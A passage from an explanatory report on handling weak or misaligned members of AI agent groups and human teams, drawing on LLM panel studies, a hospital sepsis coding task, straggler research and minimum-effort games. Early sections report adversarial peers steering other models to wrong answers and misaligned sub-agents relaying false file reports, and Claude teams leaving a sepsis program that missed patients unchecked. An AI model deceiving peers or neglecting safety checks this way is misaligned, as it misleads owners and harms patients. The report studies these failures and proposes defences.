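Final accuracy is a better guide. The Llama models finished at 42% in the uniform panel, 71% with the honest peer and 22% with the adversarial one. The benefit of an honest peer is 29 points and the harm from an adversarial one is 20, so the break-even probability that the peer is adversarial is 29/49, or 59%. This figure assumes that a wrong answer does the same damage whatever its cause. An adversary that chooses which wrong answer to promote may do more damage, in which case the owner should require a lower probability before adding the peer.

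Adding an honest model from another family can also help when a group already has a misaligned member. Nilayam and colleagues looked at questions that every honest member first answered correctly, and counted how often at least one of those members ended with a wrong answer.

| Honest model and test | No adversary | Two honest copies, one adversarial copy | One honest copy, one adversarial copy, honest GPT-OSS-120B |
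|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The last column counts GPT-OSS-120B as one of the honest members. It is much better than Llama-70B at these math problems, so some of the improvement may come from replacing an easily misled member with a steadier one. The experiment doesn't show how much comes from using a different model family.

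### When a weak member alone sees the evidence

Weak peers had little influence in these panels partly because every member could read the question and work out the answer. A sub-agent that is the only one to read the files has an advantage that doesn't depend on its ability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a strong orchestrator has seen no evidence. It can only guess, so it is right half the time. If a weak sub-agent that reads the file is right 80% of the time, the orchestrator has good reason to accept its report.

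If the sub-agent that reads a file for an orchestrator is misaligned, the orchestrator will probably repeat its false report, as models did with misled workers in the tests of delegated reading. An orchestrator that cannot read the file itself can give it to several readers. Three are enough to outvote one misaligned reader on a question with two possible answers, if both honest readers are right. The readers must also work separately so that the misaligned one cannot influence the others. Using several readers does not protect the group from a convincing forgery, which may deceive all three.

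### Lapses that no single member causes

A group can also act less safely than its members would alone, even if none of them is misaligned. *Aligning AI Teams* compared single Claude models with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

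The agents had to choose between two conflicting goals, saving lives and saving money. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how safe a team of the same model will be on another task.

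The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on its own part, so teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data and discover that it missed patients. Agents that did discover this were less likely to fix it. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it left nobody responsible for the result.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 3.9 points. These behaviours account statistically for 84% of the gap, but they may not have caused all of it, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task,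 the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap.

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much each change improved safety compared with an ordinary team. Safety means the share of sepsis cases the program caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
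| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, including other coders' files. The manager wrote the safety document, a specification for the whole system, before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

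The combination was the most reliable remedy, although it did not fully close the gap on the news task. A higher safety score is not always better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case at four times the target cost. The goal was therefore to match the balance that a single agent chose.

Peer review among coders did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. In another test, on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. All the tests used Claude models, so teams of other models may respond differently.

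Appointing a safety lead gives one member influence over everyone's work, which makes the group more vulnerable if that member is misaligned. The owner should give the role to the member with the best record in alignment tests and log the changes that member makes. Checking the finished program with a separate test that the lead cannot edit would limit the damage if the owner chose a misaligned member.

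## Choosing between throttling, exclusion and compensation

Once swap tests show that one member limits the group, the owner has to decide whether to slow the others down, leave that member out or help it. The owner can narrow the choice by answering five questions.

1. Does the task need every member? If a member's contribution is indispensable, the group can exclude that member only if another can take over its work.
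2. What spare capacity would the group lose? A slow robot may still be able to stand in for a broken one.
3. Is the weakness temporary, fixed or chosen? A group can wait for a temporary weakness to pass. If a member does less than it could, its incentives matter more than its ability.
4. What does help cost? Effort that strong members spend on a weak one is lost to their own work.
5. Who has the right to decide? Members with different owners may reject the choice that is best for the group as a whole.

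These questions assume that the weak member shares the group's goal. Helping a misaligned member would only make it more effective, so the group's choice is between excluding it and limiting its influence.

### Five robots with unequal speeds

Suppose five robots each carry 100 kg across a site. Their top speeds with this load are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 0.8 m/s, and they have to stay together to keep radio contact. The group's transport rate is its total load multiplied by its speed.

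| Response | Load | Speed | Transport rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling: all five move at the slowest robot's speed | 500 kg | 0.8 m/s | 400 kg·m/s |
| Exclusion: the slowest robot and its load stay behind | 400 kg | 1.8 m/s | 720 kg·m/s |
| Compensation: the others take part of the slowest robot's load | 500 kg | 1.4 m/s | 700 kg·m/s |

Throttling does badly because four robots must slow to less than half their speed to keep a fifth of the load. However, it needs no spare strength or transfer of work. It can still be the right response when members have to behave alike, such as vehicles in a platoon that share a braking limit.

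A general rule follows from comparing the first two rows. Let n robots carry equal loads m, and let the slowest move at speed v and the next slowest at speed w. Keeping the slowest gives a rate of nmv, and leaving it behind gives (n − 1)mw. Keeping it is therefore better only if

v > w(n − 1)/n.

In a group of five robots, the slowest is worth keeping if its speed exceeds 80% of the next slowest robot's, which is 1.44 m/s here. This threshold rises to 90% with ten robots and 99% with a hundred, because a large group loses little by leaving one member behind. If the loads differ, the slowest robot's speed has to exceed w(1 − s), where w is the next slowest robot's speed and s is the slowest robot's share of the total load. For example, a robot that carries 40% of the load has to exceed 60% of the next slowest robot's speed.

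The same threshold of 1.44 m/s applies to compensation. Sharing the load gives 1.4 m/s, which is close enough that a 3% measurement error could reverse the ranking. The owner could also leave the slow robot behind and divide its load among the other four. If they can carry 125 kg each at more than 1.44 m/s, this is better than any of the responses in the table.

Testing one removal at a time can give the wrong answer when several members are weak. If five robots carry 100 kg each, and three can move at 2.0 m/s but two only at 0.8, the group transports 400 kg·m/s. Removing one slow robot reduces this to 320, because the other still limits the group to 0.8 m/s, but removing both raises it to 600.

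### When all five loads must arrive

Comparing options by transport rate assumes that four loads arriving quickly are a good substitute for five arriving slowly. If the robots are carrying five parts of one machine, the fifth part is worth as much as the other four together. Over one kilometre, throttling delivers all five parts in 1,250 seconds, while sharing the load delivers them in 714 seconds.

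If the slower robot were excluded, the four faster robots would have to go back for the fifth load. Three journeys at 1.8 m/s take 1,667 seconds, so exclusion is now the slowest response instead of the fastest. Throttling is faster even if the robots cannot share the load.

Spare capacity can reverse the choice too. Suppose the job needs at least four robots to arrive, and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking down on the way. A group of five succeeds 97.7% of the time and a group of four only 81.5%. If a broken robot's 100 kg is lost, the average transport rate is 656 kg·m/s for sharing and 586 for exclusion. These figures assume a broken robot does not hold the others back, as the robots with dead motors did in the swarm experiments.

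### Waiting, dropping and duplicating

If the slow robot only needs a short repair, the group can wait. Suppose the repaired robot can keep up at 1.8 m/s and the route is D metres long. Waiting t seconds delivers 500 kg in t + D/1.8 seconds, while leaving at once without it delivers 400 kg in D/1.8 seconds. Waiting gives a higher average delivery rate if t is less than D/7.2, which is about 139 seconds on a one-kilometre route.

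Computer engineers face this decision whenever they divide a job among many machines. A machine that takes unusually long over its part is called a straggler. Training a large AI model involves many steps, and usually all the machines have to finish one step before any of them can start the next.

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) used records of training jobs on one cluster to estimate the waste caused by stragglers. Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs and wasted 10.4% of all processor time. More than a tenth of the jobs wasted at least 21.3% of their time, and about 1% wasted at least 45%.

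Fewer than 3% of the machines caused the slowdown in the jobs that ran more than three times slower than they should have. Under the rule for unequal loads, machines that do 3% of the work are worth waiting for only if they run at 97% or more of the others' speed. These were far slower, so replacing them would have been better than waiting. Dropping them without replacing them might not have worked, because a machine may hold a part of the model that no other machine has.

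Engineers can also duplicate slow tasks. Programs such as MapReduce give a copy of the task to another machine and accept whichever result arrives first (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*).

Suppose 100 machines each do one task per round, which normally takes 10 seconds but takes 60 seconds 1% of the time. At least one machine is slow in 63% of rounds, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634. The table compares the three responses if the group acts after 12 seconds.

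| Response | Average time per round | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every result | 41.7 s | Idle machines |
| Start a copy of each unfinished task | 18.0 s | About one extra task per round |
| Drop unfinished tasks | 11.3 s | About 1% of the results |

Duplicating a slow task on another machine avoids most of the waiting and adds only about 1% more work, but it helps only if the first machine caused the delay. If the task itself is long, the copy will be just as slow. Dropping late results is also risky when tasks are long, because the missing results will tend to be the difficult ones. A group of language models that ignores late answers may lose the answers to the questions that needed the most thought.

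### Letting agents choose their own tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured stragglers in teams of up to five language-model agents working through 20 small programming tasks. In one version, each agent had a fixed list of tasks. In the other, agents chose their own tasks, so a fast agent could take tasks that a slow one had not started. The straggler gap is how much longer the slowest agent took in a round than the average agent.

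| Median result | Fixed assignments | Agents choose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straggler gap | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |
| Speed compared with a single agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |

Free choice nearly halved the wait for the slowest agent, but it made the typical team slower than one agent working alone. An owner who looked only at that wait would choose the worse arrangement. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work or began tasks before the parts they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything.

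A compromise would be to keep fixed assignments and reassign a task only when it is late. The experiment did not include this, although Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing the methods that distributed systems use to balance work. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so the stragglers came from ordinary variation in response times. A permanently weaker model might choose tasks that it does badly, and free choice of tasks would not prevent this.

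The speed a team loses by removing a slow agent depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up with s equal agents as 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the work done in parallel. If p is 0.9, going from five agents to four lowers the limit from 3.57 to 3.08, a loss of 14%. If p is 0.5, it falls from 1.67 to 1.60, a loss of 4%. Excluding an agent therefore slows the team only slightly when most of the work has to happen in sequence, unless that agent is the only one that can do a step.

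### Telling inability from unwillingness

Waiting for a weaker member or helping it makes less sense if it could do better but doesn't. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* separated this problem from a lack of ability by automating half of its information-sharing task, in which ten copies of a model each held pieces that the others needed. When software made all the requests, a poor result suggested that agents were not sharing. When software answered all the requests, a poor result suggested that agents were not asking properly or submitting finished work. The table gives results as a percentage of the score from perfect play.

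| Model | Ordinary runs | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

On this evidence, o3 could do the work but shared too little, which calls for an incentive to share. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but did the rest of the work poorly, and that problem calls for clearer instructions.

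The result for o3-mini shows that the test can mislead. In ordinary runs, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, but it did far worse when software made the requests automatically. These requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case its low score is weak evidence of unwillingness. An owner who uses this method should also check how often the member responds under normal conditions.

### How low effort spreads

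Economists study chosen weakness with minimum-effort games, in which the lowest effort in the group determines the benefit for everyone. The best-known experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

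Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

Each player does best by matching the lowest effort they expect from the others, so every common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing alone. Choosing 7 instead of 1 costs an extra 60 cents and earns an extra $1.20 if all the others choose 7. If we assume that otherwise somebody will choose 1, then choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 0.60/1.20, or 50%. More generally, this chance must exceed the cost of a unit of effort divided by its return.

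In a pair, the player needs to be just over 50% confident that the other person will choose 7. In a group of 15, the player needs the same confidence that all 14 others will. If they decide independently, each must choose 7 with a probability of more than 95%, since 0.952¹⁴ is about 0.5. A group can therefore fail even when almost everybody is willing to work hard.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report in *When and Why?* that when groups of 14 to 16 people played up to ten rounds in a row, their efforts quickly fell towards 1, even though everyone was able to choose 7. Pairs reached the highest effort when they stayed together, but not when people met a new partner each round.

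The collapse in effort is a strong objection to throttling when the weakest player could do more but chooses not to. Each player who lowers their effort to match the weakest avoids a loss, but also gives the others a reason to expect low effort in the next round.

Such a collapse is not inevitable. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from a wider review that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Coordination improved when high effort earned larger rewards, when effort cost less, and when groups played more rounds, although not always enough to reach the best outcome.

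### Freedom to choose partners

Exclusion can change the behavior of a member that is weak by choice. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let people choose whom to play with, which raised earnings by about 50%. According to their 2011 working paper, groups of 8 or 24 played for 30 rounds with the payoffs from the 1990 experiment converted into points, so each player earned 130 points when everyone chose 7. In half of the treatments, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the other half, two people interacted only if both agreed, and each player's earnings were proportional to the share of the group they interacted with.

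| | 8 people, fixed group | 8 people, free choice | 24 people, fixed group | 24 people, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| Average lowest effort | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| Group's earnings per round (points) | 630 | 913 | 1,493 | 2,444 |

The payoffs allow the same comparison between throttling and exclusion as the robots' speeds do. Suppose that one of eight players chooses 5 and the rest choose 7. A player who matches the 5 and keeps all seven partners earns 110 points. A player who stays at 7 and excludes the weak player keeps six of the seven partners and earns slightly more, 130 × 6/7 ≈ 111 points. If the weak player chose 6, matching would be better, earning 120 points. In a group of 24, exclusion earns 124 points, which is more than matching a 6 would earn.

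People excluded partners for low effort. When a partner's effort was the lowest among a player's partners and below the player's own, the two lost their connection in the next round 38.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the partner's effort was at least as high as the player's. Of the excluded players who had made the least effort, 72% then raised it.

Exclusion mostly disappeared once it had raised effort. In the groups of eight, the share of possible connections that people used fell from 78% to 74% by the third round, then rose and stayed above 90% from the ninth. In nine of the ten groups, everyone was choosing effort level 7 within ten rounds. Someone who saw only the later rounds would have seen little exclusion and might have missed that the threat of it was sustaining the effort.

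In 52% of cases, excluding a partner reduced a player's short-term earnings, because the player lost the partner immediately and the benefit, if any, came later. One player in a large group kept returning to low effort, and some of the others eventually excluded that player for good. Effort also slipped in the last round, when low effort could no longer lead to exclusion.

The conditions also favoured exclusion, because everyone could see everyone's full history of effort and any excluded player could improve at once. A robot with worn motors cannot do so, and excluding it removes its weakness without correcting it. Where members see only the group's result, they may exclude the wrong member. There were also only three large groups of each kind.

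### Minimum-effort games among language models

Language models choose high effort more readily than people do. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in a ten-player minimum-effort game with efforts from 0 to 10. The models came within 20% of the best outcome in 64% of cases. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models consistently chose efficient values in minimum-effort games and scored well above people.

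Several features of the test by Kumar and colleagues make this less reassuring. The instructions stated that everyone would do best if all players chose 10, which may explain part of the result. Some small models chose almost the maximum, but they also went to extremes in other games where that was harmful, so they may not have been considering what the other players would do. All ten players ran on the same model, so the test did not show how a cooperative model responds to a less cooperative one.

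High effort in the game also did not consistently predict good teamwork. Kumar and colleagues gave the same models a shared budget and asked them to analyse data and write scientific reports. Models that chose more effort in the game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality. The game alone is therefore a poor basis for an owner's choice of members.

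Copies of a model may coordinate less well in other games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of copies coordinated well without communicating, particularly when they had to choose the same action to succeed, but teams were far less reliable.

A short message can greatly increase cooperation in groups of different models. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested four different models in a stag hunt, a related game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each model could send one word before choosing. This was a pilot study, and the game did not reward a model for acting against its message.

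Groups can also protect themselves by contributing more than the minimum. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), members had to reach a common target. When everyone else contributed exactly a fair share, the group often failed if one partner stopped contributing in the last round. A group that contributed more than its share could still reach the target. This is compensation in advance, and its drawback is that the group contributes extra even when no partner falls short.

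People can put in less effort when others in their group might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, gave groups of four people a minimum-effort game with efforts from 0 to 20 hours. People who could not use AI themselves chose an average of 12.6 hours when nobody could, and 10.4 when others might. This is a fall of 18%, although the paper reports about 21%. The game lasted one round, so the experiment did not show whether the difference would grow or disappear with experience.

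### Paying the weakest contributor

A member may do little because it loses more from effort than it gains. In the eight-person game, raising the group's lowest effort by one unit earns every player 20 points, and each unit of effort normally costs a player 10. If a unit cost one player 30, that player would lose 10 points on each and keep its effort at 1, while the other seven would each gain 10 points per unit if everyone raised their effort together. They could pay the weak player just over 10 points per unit, or about 1.5 each, and still gain about 8.5 each.

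The payment makes sense as long as the weak player loses less on each unit than the 70 points the others gain together, which with these figures means any cost below 90 points a unit. Economists such as Todd Sandler have applied this reasoning to global public goods. A rich country may protect itself better by paying for disease control in a poorer one than by spending more at home. Giving a weak agent in a chain of language models extra attempts is the same kind of subsidy, in computing time instead of money.

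Experiments support the idea that lowering the cost of effort helps players coordinate on high effort. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes a two-player game by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which players chose efforts from 110 to 170. When effort cost 10% of its return, players coordinated well at 170. When it cost 90%, they chose 110 about half the time. Matching efforts were an equilibrium in both versions, but to justify choosing 170, a player had to be only 10% confident that the other would do the same in the first version, and 90% confident in the second.

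A subsidy may have to be permanent, though. In some sessions of the 1990 experiment, van Huyck and colleagues removed the penalty for deviating from the group's minimum effort, and players soon reached the efficient outcome. When the original payoffs returned, effort collapsed again. Members can also exaggerate their costs to attract a subsidy, and each of the others would rather let someone else pay for it. An owner who controls all the members avoids this free-riding by paying the subsidy from a common budget.

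### Adapting to a partner that cannot be changed

Sometimes a capable agent cannot replace its partner, pay it, or agree on a method with it beforehand. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed this as the problem of ad hoc teamwork. The aim is to design an agent that can cooperate well with unfamiliar teammates by learning what they do and adjusting its own behaviour.

The minimum-effort game shows what such an agent has to find out. Suppose it plays in a pair, with the same payoffs in points, and its partner starts at an effort of 1 and then copies the agent's previous choice. If the agent also chooses 1 every time, it earns 70 points per round. If it always chooses 7, it earns 10 in the first round and 130 in each later round, so its total is higher from the third round on.

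If the partner can never go above 4, the agent earns 70 points per round by continuing to choose 7 and 100 by matching the 4, so it should throttle itself. If the partner never moves from 1, choosing 7 earns the agent 60 fewer points per round than matching the 1. The agent should therefore try a high effort briefly, watch the response and settle on the level that the partner can reach.

Learning a partner's limits by trial and error can be too dangerous where one mistake causes harm. For example, a truck cannot safely brake hard to find out how well the truck behind it brakes. The agent may also adapt in the wrong direction, as o3 did when it partly copied its weaker partner's style in the maze conversations. Finally, a strong agent that adapts well makes its partner's weakness harder to see, so the owner may put off a replacement that would have been cheaper.

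### Members with different owners

An owner who controls the whole group can choose the response with the best total result. When there are several owners, that response may go against the interests of some of them. Suppose each of the five robots belongs to a different firm, and each firm values only the transport of its own 100 kg.

| Response | Each of the four faster robots' owners | Slowest robot's owner | Total |
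|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| Exclusion | 180 | 0 | 720 |
| Sharing the load at 1.4 m/s | 140 | 140 | 700 |
| Sharing the load at 1.5 m/s | 150 | 150 | 750 |

The four owners prefer exclusion even at 1.5 m/s, where sharing produces the higher total. But each of them loses 30 by helping at that speed, so the fifth owner could pay each slightly more than 30 and still keep almost 30. At 1.4 m/s, the four would need at least 160 between them, and the fifth owner gains only 140. A deal can satisfy everyone only if the robots can share the load at more than 1.44 m/s, the threshold from the original rule.

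Who pays depends on the members' initial rights. If a contract guarantees the slowest robot a place, the other four owners cannot simply exclude it. They could instead pay its owner to withdraw, since each of them gains 100 by moving from throttling to exclusion and the slowest robot's owner loses only 80.

The three responses also need different kinds of consent. A member that is free to leave can exclude a partner by withdrawing, as in the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, where either side could refuse to interact. Throttling requires every stronger member to accept a limit, and compensation requires someone to give up resources. Owners should therefore agree before the work starts on how to measure weakness, who may remove a member and how an excluded member can return. After a failure, each owner will have a reason to prefer the rule that puts the loss on someone else.
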